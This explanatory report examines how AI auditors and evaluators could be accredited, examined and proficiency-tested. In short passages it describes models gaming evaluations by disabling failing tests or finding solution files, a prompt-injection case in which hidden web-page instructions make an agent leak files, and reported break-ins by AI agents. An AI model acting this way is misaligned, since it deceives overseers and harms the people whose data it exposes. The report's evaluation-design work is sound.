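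UKAS divides its findings into mandatory ones, which are clear breaches of the requirements, and recommended improvements. A new applicant has up to three months to deal with them. A UKAS employee who took no part in the assessment then decides whether to grant accreditation, after checking whether the assessors sampled enough and whether their evidence supports their recommendation. This is a sensible check on careless assessors, but it relies on what they wrote down. According to UKAS's *The Accreditation Decision-Making Process*, its staff make about 2,000 such decisions a year and query about 15 per cent of them with the assessment team. Fewer than 1 per cent need further work that involves the customer.

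Accreditation runs in four-year cycles, with surveillance in each of the first three years and a full reassessment in the fourth. UKAS can visit with little or no notice, and can suspend or withdraw accreditation. It publishes a schedule of what each firm is accredited to do. Buyers should read this schedule, because a firm accredited to certify information security could truthfully call itself accredited while selling AI audits that nobody has assessed.

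### Laboratories and certifiers

Testing and calibration laboratories follow ISO/IEC 17025. They have to validate their methods by showing that each one measures what it is supposed to measure. They also have to work out the uncertainty of their results, which is the range in which the true value probably lies. They must be able to trace their measurements to recognised references, and they take part in proficiency tests. UKAS assessors watch staff take measurements, inspect the equipment and examine how the staff calculate uncertainty.

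An AI evaluator should be able to do some of this already. Suppose a model refuses all 1,000 harmful requests that an evaluator drew at random from a larger set. The evaluator should report that the failure rate across the whole set could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Validating the method is much harder. A laboratory that measures lead in water can test its method on a sample containing a known amount of lead, but nobody has a reference model with an agreed true level of ability to help make a biological weapon. The result also depends on how well the evaluator draws out the model's abilities, so two evaluators could follow the same written method and get different answers because one writes better prompts.

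ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that certify management systems, does not require this kind of measurement. The methods it lists, as reproduced by NABCB, are interviews, observation of processes and activities, and review of documents and records. Certifiers may use other methods but don't have to. They work in two stages, first studying the design of the client's system and then checking whether the client follows it. They agree the dates with the client in advance and name the auditors early enough for the client to object to any of them. Someone who did not carry out the audit decides whether to grant the certificate. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year between full audits.

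### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

Since July 2025, certifiers of AI management systems have had an extra standard, ISO/IEC 42006. BSI, which published the British edition, said hundreds of British firms were offering AI assurance, many of these services came from AI developers, and there were too few qualified auditors. It warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers. BSI sells accredited certification, so it has a commercial interest, but its description matches what practitioners told Fathom.

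ISO/IEC 42006 sets minimum requirements for each auditor:

- education or training equivalent to university level
- four years of full-time work in IT or data protection, and a year or more of work involving AI
- 24 hours of training that includes auditing AI management systems
- at least ten days of auditing, or three full audits of management systems, in the past five years, under the supervision of a more experienced auditor.

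A data protection specialist who had spent a year on an AI project and some time auditing quality management could meet these requirements after a three-day course. That person might be very good at noticing that nobody is responsible for a risk, but unable to tell whether a test of a language model makes sense.

Team leaders need more experience, including supervised audits under someone who has conducted at least three audits against ISO/IEC 42001. Few such people existed when the standard came out, so for up to two years after 2025 certifiers may accept experience of information security audits instead. Canada had the same difficulty even earlier. *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025) describes how the Standards Council of Canada accredited its first AI certifier, MHM Advisory, while ISO/IEC 42006 was still a draft, and used a pilot to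 decide what competence to expect. The earliest accreditations in a new field rest on less experience, among both the auditors and the people assessing them.

The standard requires every auditor to understand the basic concepts of AI and the life cycle of an AI system. The team as a whole, though not each member, must also have deeper knowledge of risk assessment, data quality, bias, algorithms and machine learning. It must also be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the part of the management system that should have prevented it, which is probably the most demanding skill required.

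A certifier can fill gaps in an audit team's knowledge with technical experts. An expert advises the team under an auditor's direction but may not act as an auditor, and the certifier decides case by case what the expert needs to know. For example, a team auditing a company that makes software for reading X-rays could bring in a radiologist. This works only if the auditors know when they need help and understand the expert's warnings well enough to turn them into findings.

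To keep certifiers independent, ISO/IEC 42006 also bars them from advising their certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. Before the audit, the certifier must ask whether the client will withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. If the team can't do an adequate audit without that material, the certifier must tell the client that the audit cannot go ahead.

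Even a careful audit under these rules provides little evidence of how a model behaves. If a company's customer service chatbot might give dangerous medical advice, the auditors would look for evidence that the company had identified this risk, made someone responsible for it, tested the chatbot and kept the results. If the test consisted of 20 easy questions, a good auditor might object, but these standards don't require the audit team to ask the chatbot any more questions. The company can also replace the underlying model several times during the certificate's three-year term. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services.

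Sartoretto reports a similar finding from the Canadian pilot, that ISO/IEC 42001 is intentionally general. The Standards Council concluded that in higher-risk settings the standard should be combined with sector-specific or use-specific schemes that add testable criteria.

### Singapore's accreditation for AI testers

Singapore accredits firms for testing AI systems themselves. The AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), runs the AI Tester Accreditation Programme. It has opened, and on 14 October 2026 IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, announced the first five accredited firms. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) names them as AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. (The Singapore Accreditation Council has a separate programme for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001.)

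Under AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, the technical assessment compares the testing services a firm claims to offer with guidelines such as IMDA's starter kit for testing applications built on language models. The other criteria cover the firm's track record, finances, capacity to do the work, commitment to doing business in Singapore, and whether its declared business matches what it can do. Solvency and a local presence matter to a buyer who needs the job finished, but they don't show whether the firm can find faults.

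Accreditation lasts 12 months and applies only to specific kinds of testing. The term is far shorter than the UKAS cycle, which makes sense when methods change so quickly. The foundation warns that accreditation does not guarantee that a system is safe. The firms assess a defined set of risks at one moment. Their assessments leave out later updates, risks that emerge afterwards, differences in how customers deploy the system, and problems caused by connecting it to other companies' software. Those exclusions could cover most of the failures of an AI agent that uses a dozen outside tools.

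The foundation charges no fee, so it has no direct financial reason to accept weak applicants. But it also wants to build up the industry and offers to introduce accredited firms to customers, which gives it a reason to be lenient. Ng encouraged more experienced testing firms to apply. The published criteria don't require applicants to find known faults, so meeting them doesn't show whether the five firms would find more faults than unaccredited rivals.

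Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers* reports that CREST, an industry body for security testers, has also opened accreditation for firms that test AI systems. All of these schemes need agreed methods to compare a firm's work against. *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*, from ICAEW, the English chartered accountants' institute, says the main drawback of accrediting AI assurance firms in Britain is that it relies on technical standards. Singapore has proposed an international standard for benchmarking and red-teaming generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, which should make results easier to reproduce and compare, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*. The standard would give accreditation bodies more to check, but two laboratories can reproduce each other's results and both miss the same fault.

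### Notified bodies under the EU AI Act

The EU's notified bodies have legal powers that ordinary certifiers lack. A national authority designates each one, and an applicant can support its case with an accreditation certificate or other evidence. The AI Act requires a notified body to be independent of the developers it assesses, carry insurance, protect confidential information, and have enough permanent staff with experience of the relevant types of AI, data and legal requirements. A notified body may subcontract some tasks, but it needs enough expertise to judge the subcontractor's work.

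A notified body examines the developer's quality management system and the technical documentation for the AI system. It can see the training and test data where relevant, and demand further tests. If the developer's tests are unsatisfactory, it must run adequate tests itself. It can also get access to the trained model and its parameters once it has exhausted other reasonable ways of checking. A competent notified body could therefore learn much more about a model's behaviour than an auditor working to ISO/IEC 42001.

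These powers apply to a small part of the market. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, developers assess their own systems. Developers of biometric systems can also do this if they fully apply the EU's harmonised standards. Otherwise, they need a notified body. AI inside products such as medical devices goes through the existing checks for those products.

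The European Commission lists notified bodies, with the scope of each, in a public database called NANDO. Countries were slow to set up the national authorities that must designate these bodies. The Commission cited this delay, and delays in producing standards, among its reasons for proposing in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk rules.

### The PIP breast implants

The best-known failure of a notified body involved the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women. For years it filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel in its approved design. PIP's notified body, the German certification company TÜV Rheinland, had approved its quality system. French health inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after reports of unusually many ruptures. A Marseille court convicted the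 company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud in 2013.

TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, each time with advance notice. It did not inspect the implants or the company's business records. Mas told police that his staff hid the evidence before these visits. A German patient who sued TÜV Rheinland argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved silicone.

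Her case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017) that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But they had to take all necessary steps once there was evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected her claim. In France, the Paris Court of Appeal found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

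Witnessed audits would probably not have exposed the problem. An observer would have seen auditors following accepted procedures at a factory that had prepared for the visit. Those procedures worked only if the manufacturer was honest about what it put in the implants. The EU later required notified bodies for medical devices to make unannounced visits at least once every five years. An AI developer could commit a similar fraud by giving the auditor one version of a model and its customers another, so an auditor needs a way to confirm that the two are the same.

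### The Ali Enterprises fire

On 11 September 2012 a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi killed more than 250 people. About three weeks earlier, the Italian company RINA had certified the factory under SA8000, a standard for working conditions that includes health and safety. RINA had relied on a local firm to carry out the inspection. Social Accountability Accreditation Services had accredited RINA to certify factories under SA8000.

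Survivors described locked exits and barred windows. An inspector could have noticed these by walking round and trying the doors, which is much easier than finding the wrong silicone in a sealed implant. Forensic Architecture, a research group at the University of London, simulated the fire in 2018 and concluded that inadequate safety measures had made it far deadlier.

Early Pakistani inquiries blamed an electrical fault, but in 2020 a Karachi court found that the fire was arson connected with extortion and sentenced two men to death. That finding does not explain why so many people could not get out. Survivors and relatives sued KiK, a German retailer and the factory's main customer. A court in Dortmund dismissed the case in 2019 because they had sued too late, so it never considered the quality of the inspection. RINA has denied responsibility for the deaths.

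ISO/IEC 42006 forbids certifiers to outsource audits against ISO/IEC 42001 to other organisations, though they can still contract individual auditors. This makes it clearer who is responsible for the work, but it doesn't ensure that the auditor tests whether controls work in practice.

### The case for accreditation

Two disasters can't show how often accredited auditors fail. Certifiers issue many certificates, and successful audits, such as one that gets a factory to unlock its fire exits, don't make the news. Accreditation also checks things that customers would struggle to check themselves, such as conflicts of interest, staff training and how a firm handles complaints. Jose Costa of MHM Advisory, quoted by Sartoretto, warns that without accreditation there is no independent check on a certifier's competence or impartiality. His firm benefits from that argument, but an unsupervised certifier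 can sell certificates to anyone who pays.

There is less evidence that accreditation improves performance. UKAS's *What is accreditation?* (2022) cites a 2013 study from Birkbeck, University of London, which estimated that accreditation was worth about £1 billion a year to the British economy. That benefit could come from easier trade as well as from better audits.

Hospitals offer a more direct comparison, though of accredited care rather than accredited auditing. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam et al., 2018) compared privately accredited hospitals with hospitals inspected by state agencies. Among patients with common medical conditions, 10.2 per cent died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6 per cent at the others, a difference that was not statistically significant by the study's threshold. Readmissions were slightly lower at accredited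 hospitals, and surgical death rates were about the same. Both groups were inspected, so the study doesn't show what would happen without inspections. It suggests that paying for a more prestigious inspector may make little difference to patient outcomes.

A buyer choosing between two otherwise similar AI auditors should still prefer the one accredited for the work, because an accreditation body has at least read its procedures, checked its staff and watched it do a few jobs. The body could strengthen this evidence by arriving unannounced and choosing which client files to open, rather than reviewing files the auditor had prepared.

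## What do examinations and personal certificates prove?

Accreditation covers a whole firm, but the quality of an audit depends on the people who carry it out, and examinations and personal certificates offer some evidence about them. The closest comparison for AI auditing is penetration testing, in which clients pay testers to break into their computer systems. Those clients also struggle to judge the work. Penetration testers have had demanding practical exams for years, while the best-known credentials for AI auditors still rely mainly on written exams.

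### A day to break into six machines

One of the best-known practical exams leads to the Offensive Security Certified Professional (OSCP) certificate from the training company OffSec. Anyone can take it. The candidate connects to a private network of six vulnerable machines and has 23 hours and 45 minutes to break into them, including time to eat and sleep, then another 24 hours to submit a report. OffSec supervises every exam remotely.

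Three of the machines stand alone and are worth 20 points each, 10 for getting in and 10 for gaining full control. The other three form a small office network worth 40 points. For this part, OffSec gives candidates a username and password, as if they had already stolen an employee's login. The pass mark is 70 out of 100.

The candidate must prove each success by retrieving the contents of a file that only someone with the right level of access can read. The report must describe every step well enough for a competent reader to repeat the attack, and a candidate who documents too little may receive zero points for that machine. OffSec bans mass vulnerability scanners, tools that exploit weaknesses automatically, and AI chatbots.

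A practical exam on an unfamiliar machine tests much more than a multiple-choice paper, which shows the candidate the right answer alongside some wrong ones. Someone who knows 60 per cent of the answers and guesses the rest from four options will score about 70 per cent. The practical exam lists no options, so the candidate has to work out what is running, guess where it might be weak, test the guess, and give up on it if it leads nowhere. Testers spend much of their working lives doing this.

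But the candidate knows that every machine has a way in, while a tester working for a real client doesn't know whether there is one. The exam therefore gives some evidence about a tester's detection rate but little about whether the tester can recognise a secure system or decide when to stop looking. A candidate can also get full marks by finding one way into each machine, whereas a client needs to know about all of them. And a candidate can pass without fully controlling any of the three stand-alone machines, by taking over the office network and getting basic access to each of the three.

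OffSec also chooses the targets, so the exam doesn't test scoping, which means agreeing with the client on what to test, against which threats and for how long. A scoping mistake can make skilled work almost worthless. For example, an AI evaluator might test a chatbot thoroughly and find no problems, even though the main danger comes from the client's plan to connect it to customers' email accounts.

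### From an exam pass to government work

In Britain, companies that test government systems usually work under CHECK, a scheme run by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Testers qualified through approved exams until November 2024, when the NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) began requiring professional titles from the UK Cyber Security Council, the profession's self-regulatory body, instead. Team members need the Practitioner title, and team leaders need at least the next title up, Principal. Everyone needs security clearance, and leaders must also have a record of satisfactory work with customers.

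Testers still need to pass a recognised exam to hold the title. CREST offers one exam for team members and two for team leaders, one in infrastructure and one in web applications. It says that a pass "merely demonstrates technical competence" and does not replace the scheme's other requirements. Testers must pass again every three years, and CREST says they must also complete 75 hours of professional development in that time. According to The Cyber Scheme, a company that wants to join CHECK must submit two recent test reports written by its proposed team leader.

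The standard covers the judgement that the OSCP leaves out. A team leader has to identify the testing that would give a full picture of the system's weaknesses. If the customer asks for a test that won't help, the company must say so, suggest an alternative, and record its advice and the customer's decision in the report. If the customer puts a critical component off limits, the testers must assess it some other way, for example by checking whether its software is up to date. The report must also explain any sampling and any restrictions the customer imposed.

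AI auditing could copy these rules almost word for word. A reader would learn a lot from a report stating that the evaluator asked for three weeks and the developer allowed four days.

Every CHECK company's contracts with customers must also allow it to give the NCSC a copy of the report. The NCSC can therefore compare work from many testers, which no single customer can do, but the reports won't show what the testers missed.

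### CREST's standard for testing AI

CREST has two AI schemes for firms, and buyers could easily confuse them. The one that Simpson (2026) announced for CREST on 28 July covers firms that use AI in their own testing work. The other, Security Testing of AI, which CREST launched in August, covers firms that test their clients' AI systems.

*CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (Tarre, 2026) reports that CREST assesses a firm's technical expertise, the competence of its practitioners, its testing methods and tools, its governance and quality controls, and how it identifies risks specific to AI. The firm must also show what evidence it uses to support its conclusions. It must already hold CREST's ordinary penetration testing accreditation or apply for it at the same time.

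The scope is sensibly broad, covering the model's instructions, the data it retrieves, its memory, the tools it can use and any other systems that its output affects. Many serious failures will probably occur where the model connects to these parts. In prompt injection, for example, an attacker could hide instructions in a web page that an AI agent reads to make the agent send out confidential files.

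Tarre and IoT Insider both describe an assessment of the firm, its people and its methods, but neither mentions any exercise in which candidates attack a live AI system. By November 2026 CREST had accredited four firms. *Capture The Bug wins CREST AI security testing accolade* (Salivio, 2026) names them as Capture The Bug, Cyberis Reply, CyberLab and Swarmnetics. The accreditation should help a buyer avoid a firm that advertises AI testing without the expertise to do it, but it is weaker evidence that the individual tester can break an AI agent.

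A practical exam for AI testers seems feasible. An examiner could build a customer service agent with access to a dummy database and ask candidates to extract another customer's records. Marking would be harder than for the OSCP because the same attack on a language model may work only once in five attempts. The examiner would need to keep the model version fixed and give every candidate enough attempts to separate skill from luck. Including some agents without the weakness would also show which candidates report one anyway.

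### Credentials for AI auditors

ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, offers a credential called Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA). Applicants must already hold a recognised audit or accounting qualification, such as ISACA's own Certified Information Systems Auditor. The exam has 90 multiple-choice questions and lasts two and a half hours. The entry requirement may be more informative than the exam, since it means holders have at least learned how to plan an audit and weigh evidence. But an experienced IT auditor could pass the exam without ever having tested an AI model.

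Other certificates focus on ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. TRECCERT, a certification company, sells a Lead Auditor certificate for a standard price of €699. Candidates can take the exam online at any time, under remote supervision. A certificate like this doesn't by itself qualify anyone to audit for an accredited certifier, because ISO/IEC 42006, described in the previous section, also requires years of relevant work and supervised audits.

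No published evidence seems to show that holders of these credentials find more faults than other auditors, perhaps because the credentials are so new. Research for the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) found that assurance firms relied on training their own AI auditors because outside courses were expensive and of little practical use.

Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act give a rough idea of what traditional audit qualifications can do. The Act requires independent audits of very large online platforms, including their recommendation and moderation algorithms. Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, writes that the four largest accounting firms could handle the procedural questions, such as whether a platform had a process for managing risk. The field struggled to assess how the algorithms behaved. Brown blames this mainly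 on a lack of agreed criteria rather than on the auditors. He is not neutral, since his firm helped lobby for the Act's approach to auditing and sells a certificate for algorithm auditors, but his explanation is plausible. Without agreed criteria, examiners will also have trouble deciding which answers are right.

Even a well-established qualification sets a minimum standard and provides little information about differences among people who meet it, such as the gap Aobdia and colleagues found between specialist audit partners and others.

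### Who checks the examiners

Anyone can issue a certificate, so buyers also need to know whether the issuer runs a proper exam. ISO/IEC 17024, the international standard for bodies that certify people, covers a certifier's impartiality, how it designs and runs exams, how it decides who passes, how it monitors certificate holders, and how it handles complaints and appeals. ISO published a new edition on 31 March 2026. National accreditation bodies assess certifiers against the standard. In the United States, the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) does this, and it has accredited TRECCERT's ISO/IEC 42001 certificates.

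Accredited certifiers have to base the exam on an analysis of the job. For an AI auditor, they would list the tasks, such as reviewing a risk assessment or judging a test design, and make sure the questions cover them. This keeps out irrelevant questions, but it does not show that people with higher marks do better audits. To find that out, the certifier would have to measure candidates' work on the job.

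The new edition contains the first rules on AI in this family of standards. Melconian (2026), in *ISO/IEC 17024:2026*, explains that certifiers may use AI but must monitor and validate its output, keep humans in charge, and make sure staff know how to use the tools. ANAB has highlighted the use of AI in scheme design, marking, remote supervision, and complaints and appeals. For example, if software flags a candidate for cheating because she keeps looking away from the screen, a person should review the evidence before the certifier fails her. Melconian also expects assessors to ask whether candidates know where the certifier uses AI, and says the certifier remains responsible for tools bought from suppliers. He runs a company that sells AI integration to certifiers, so he stands to gain if they take the change seriously.

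Certifiers that ANAB already accredits have until 31 March 2029 to move to the new rules, so a certificate earned in 2027 could come from an accredited body that has not yet done so. The rules concern the certifier's own use of AI and don't establish whether an exam still measures the right skills when candidates will use AI at work.

### Auditors who cheated

Passing an exam proves little if candidates can get the answers beforehand. In August 2020 someone posted folders of notes on CREST's exams on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. NCC Group, one of Britain's largest security testing companies, acknowledged that they included some of its internal training material, and CREST investigated. Practical exams are vulnerable too, because realistic machines take time to build and examiners reuse them. A candidate who has read how to break into one mainly needs to remember the steps.

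Financial auditors have cheated on a larger scale. In June 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined EY $100 million after finding that 49 of its audit staff had sent or received answer keys for ethics exams that accountants must pass to get or keep their licences. Hundreds more had cheated on other courses, and the firm had withheld evidence of the cheating from the Commission's investigators. In April 2024 the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, fined KPMG Netherlands $25 million because hundreds of staff, including partners, had shared answers to training tests over five years and the firm had given the regulator false information.

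These cases are especially worrying because the people who cheated were auditors, whose reports are valuable only if they are honest. Their employers also had reasons to ignore the cheating, since a firm needs qualified staff to win and keep work, and staff who fail an exam have less time for paying clients.

Cheating can weaken a certificate as evidence of competence. Suppose, for example, that half the candidates are good enough for the job, and that a good candidate has an 80 per cent chance of passing and a weak one 10 per cent. If everyone takes the exam once, honestly, 89 per cent of those who pass are good enough. If a third of the weak candidates get the answers and then pass as often as the good ones, the figure falls to 71 per cent.

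Repeated attempts can do as much damage as cheating. If everyone who fails can try up to five times, and their chances of passing stay the same each time, the figure is again 71 per cent. Certificates would be more useful if they showed how many attempts the holder needed.

### When an AI model can pass the exam

AI models have been passing written professional exams for several years. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had passed a simulated US bar exam. Passing a supervised exam is still evidence of a human candidate's knowledge, because the candidate has to know the material. If the exam is unsupervised, the candidate may simply have used an AI model online.

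Exams taken at home are also getting harder to supervise. In March 2026 ACCA, one of the world's largest accountancy bodies, stopped letting most candidates take its exams from home because cheating methods were advancing faster than its safeguards. A month earlier, it emerged that KPMG's Australian firm had fined a partner A$10,000 for using AI to answer a test in a training course about AI. A certificate for AI auditors that relies on an online exam taken at home now deserves some suspicion, unless the certifier can explain how it stops candidates from using chatbots.

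Practical exams have the same problem. O'Sullivan (2026) reports in *AI industry needs to 'professionalise', says deputy president of Britain's chartered institute* that in July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents worked together to target Hugging Face, a large platform for sharing AI models. He also reports that OpenAI agents had broken into Australia's repository of healthcare data. Agents that can get into working systems could probably help a candidate break into six machines that an examiner has deliberately made vulnerable. OffSec's ban on chatbots therefore works only if its supervisors can detect them.

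The ban also makes the exam less like the job. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves*, reports on a CREST survey of 26 companies that do threat-led penetration testing, in which testers imitate the methods of known attackers. Of these companies, 81 per cent used AI beyond the experimental stage, and 65 per cent expected it to support at least two-fifths of their tasks within a year. The sample is small and the companies reported their own AI use, but the results suggest that many testers who pass the exam without AI will then work with it every day.

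There is still a good argument for testing people without AI. None of the 11 companies in regulated testing that answered the survey's questions on the subject let AI carry out tests autonomously, so a person has to decide whether a proposed attack is relevant and safe. Someone who can't find weaknesses unaided may also struggle to judge whether the AI has missed one. A better exam might have two parts. In the first, candidates would work without AI. In the second, they would correct an AI assistant's draft findings, some of them wrong, which would be closer to the work clients now pay for.

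### Britain's plan for a profession

The British government's roadmap of September 2025 addressed a market of more than 524 companies employing about 12,500 people. Some certificates for AI assurance already existed, but the government found their quality hard to judge, and no organisation accredited by UKAS issued any of them. The government compared three remedies: certifying or registering individuals, certifying the processes that assurance firms use, and accrediting the firms.

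Certifying a process, such as a test for bias, would make services more consistent and help British firms sell abroad, but it can be slow and expensive. The government pointed to the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, where approval takes an average of six months to a year. It also worried that a certificate might suggest experts agreed on a method when they did not, and that firms would find it harder to update their methods afterwards. Accrediting firms would give them credibility, but the government thought there were too few technical standards to assess them against and that the firms' services varied too much.

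The government therefore preferred to build a profession, but accepted that it was too early to set up a regulator for it. People could develop skills and move between firms while the methods were still changing. The government suggested auditing as the first specialism because it was relatively mature, and cited the UK Cyber Security Council, whose titles CHECK uses, as a model.

This choice is reasonable, but it shares the difficulty that counted against the other options, in that an examiner also needs to know what a good bias test looks like. CHECK could adopt professional titles because penetration testers already had exams and agreed methods, and AI assurance has far fewer of either. A qualification could still begin with tasks that have clear answers, such as spotting that a model's training data included the test questions.

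Progress has been slow. The government did not announce the consortium that is supposed to build the profession until June 2026. BCS, the chartered institute for IT, leads it. Its first-year tasks include a voluntary code of ethics and a framework of skills and competencies, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). Under the roadmap, it is also meant to map the information that auditors need from their clients. It would work towards certifying or registering people only after this. In September, BCS's deputy president, Emma Logan, said career routes in the field were still developing.

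techUK, a trade association, leads the consortium's industry advisory group and says it will represent companies that build, buy and deploy AI. They know what auditors will face in practice, but developers among them could also end up paying the auditors, and might prefer a code that asks little of either side. It would help if the consortium published their comments on its drafts.

Brown says the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors is working on a similar plan from within the field, including a code of conduct and a way of recognising training courses. A code can require auditors to turn down work they aren't competent to do and to report findings that a client would rather hide. It deals more with whether auditors are willing to report faults than with whether they can find them, and it works only if someone investigates complaints and can expel members. CREST has such a process,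 and its chief executive told Infosecurity Magazine that its July scheme for firms using AI falls under it. If a code is voluntary and there is no register, an auditor who breaks the rules can carry on working.

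## Can evaluators be tested by having them measure the same thing?

Proficiency tests check a laboratory's competence more directly than an exam does. Several organisations measure the same item, and an organiser scores their results against a reference value. For example, a clinical laboratory might receive a vial of blood and report how much glucose it contains. Similarly, an AI evaluator could receive a model and a set of tasks and report how often the model succeeds. Finding a reference value is difficult for AI because no model has an agreed true level of ability.

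### How a round works

ISO/IEC 17043 sets requirements for organisations that run proficiency tests, and ISO 13528 covers the statistics. The organiser prepares a batch of items and checks that they match and won't change before the laboratories test them. Each laboratory measures its item independently, preferably with its usual staff and methods, and reports the result by a deadline.

The organiser then needs a reference value. It may know the answer already, because it put a weighed amount of a substance into the item. Otherwise it can ask a laboratory with a more accurate method, or a group of expert laboratories. The cheapest option is to average the participants' own results, using a method that limits the influence of extreme values. The usual score is:

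z = (x − reference value) / σ

Here x is the laboratory's result and σ is a standard deviation that the organiser chooses, roughly the size of error it considers normal for a competent laboratory. A score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, a score outside that range but within ±3 is a warning, and a score beyond ±3 calls for action. If competent laboratories' errors follow a normal distribution with that standard deviation, about one result in 20 will fall outside ±2 by chance, and about one in 370 outside ±3, so a single warning is weak evidence of incompetence.

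A laboratory with a bad score has to find the cause, correct it, and check whether the same fault affected results already sent to customers. State of Tennessee's *Proficiency Testing (PT)* describes this process for clinical laboratories in the United States. The laboratory sends a plan of correction to a government surveyor. If it fails three rounds in a row, or three out of five, the case goes to the federal regulator, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which can order the laboratory to stop doing the test it keeps failing. A licensing authority for AI evaluators could do the same. An evaluator that repeatedly mismeasured hacking ability could lose permission to report on hacking while continuing its work on biological risks.

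### A worked example

Suppose an organiser gives several evaluators the same model and asks what share of 200 hacking tasks the model can complete. The reference success rate is 42 per cent and σ is 4 percentage points.

| Evaluator | Reported success rate | z | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 0.75 | Satisfactory |
| B | 32% | −2.5 | Warning |
| C | 28% | −3.5 | Action |

Evaluator C should check its records to find out what happened. Its software may have cut off the model's answers too early, or its instructions may have been unclear.

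Some of the spread is chance. With 200 tasks, the sampling error is √(0.42 × 0.58 / 200), or about 3.5 points, so a σ of 4 leaves little room for other differences between competent evaluators. With 800 tasks, the sampling error would fall to about 1.7 points. Both figures assume that each evaluator draws its own tasks from a large pool and lets the model try each one once. If the evaluators all use the same tasks, the chance differences shrink because nobody gets an easier set, but some may remain because the model can solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next.

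A poor evaluator can also escape detection by chance. Under the same assumptions, an evaluator whose methods lower the score by ten points on average would get at least a warning in about 73 per cent of rounds but reach the action limit in only 27 per cent. Over four rounds, it would have about a 72 per cent chance of reaching the action limit at least once, which is a good reason to test evaluators regularly.

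The formula treats high and low errors alike, which is questionable when the ability being measured is dangerous. A figure that is too low may lead a developer to release a model without the safeguards it needs, while one that is too high is more likely to cause delay and expense. An organiser could set a stricter limit for low results.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

Now suppose that the organiser calculated the 42 per cent by averaging the participants' results, and that the model can complete 60 per cent of the tasks but every evaluator elicited its abilities poorly. Evaluator A still scores a satisfactory 0.75 against the consensus, although its result is 15 points too low. A would score −3.75 against the true value and have to take corrective action.

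A better evaluator would score badly in this round. If Evaluator D found the right prompts and reported 58 per cent, it would be two points from the true figure, but its score against the consensus would be 4. The averaging method would probably treat D as an outlier and give its result little weight. D might then change the methods that had produced the best answer.

Shared mistakes like this are plausible because evaluators often use the same public software and test sets and have similarly tight budgets. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, distinguish reproducibility (others can obtain the same result) from external validity (the result holds outside the test). Their example is Meta's safety evaluation of Llama 3, which measured how readily the model complied with harmful requests but did not account for users cheaply removing its safeguards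 through further training. Reproducing the results would not have revealed that danger.

A consensus also needs many participants. ISO 13528 recommends keeping the uncertainty of the reference value below 0.3σ, which is 1.2 points in the example. If the participants' results have a standard deviation of 4 points, the standard's usual formula for a consensus requires about 18 participants. Finding 18 organisations able to test a frontier model for hacking ability would be difficult, and even then their agreement would not show that they had drawn out the model's full ability.

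### What a sound reference value would need

A better source would be a separate team with much more time, computing power and access than the participants, which could try many prompts and tools and train the model further. The reference should be the best result this team can verify, because a genuine success shows that the model has the ability, but the team could fail just by prompting the model badly.

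If a team tries 50 prompts on the same tasks and reports the highest score, that score will partly reflect luck. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of government AI institutes, calls this practice one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends developing prompts and settings on one set of tasks and using a separate set for the final result. As a starting point, it suggests keeping 20 to 30 per cent of the tasks for the final set.

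With 200 tasks, that would leave only 40 to 60 for the final measurement, with a sampling error of roughly 6 to 8 points. An organiser that wants 200 tasks in the final set may therefore need to start with about 1,000, though the Network notes that the absolute numbers matter more than the percentages. The reference team should also repeat the final tasks, because nine attempts at each of 200 tasks would bring the random error in the model's average score on those tasks below 1.2 points.

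The team then has to check that the successes are real. The Network's guidance warns that models may look up answers online, disable a test they are failing, or find a solution file left in the test environment. If the reference value includes these successes, it will be too high, and evaluators who caught the cheating will appear to have underestimated the model.

All participants must also test the same model in the same condition. Companies that host a model may compress it to save money or limit how much text it can handle at once, which can change its performance. To catch this, the Network advises evaluators to compare early results with published scores. But in a proficiency test, evaluators could adjust their methods until they matched the published figure. To prevent this, the organiser could provide one set of tasks with known scores for checking the setup, and another with secret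 reference values for the test itself.

The instructions need to state what the evaluators should measure. Otherwise, one team might report what a model can do with unlimited attempts while another reports what it usually does on its first attempt, and both could be right. An organiser could, for example, ask for the highest success rate achievable with ten attempts per task and a fixed computing budget.

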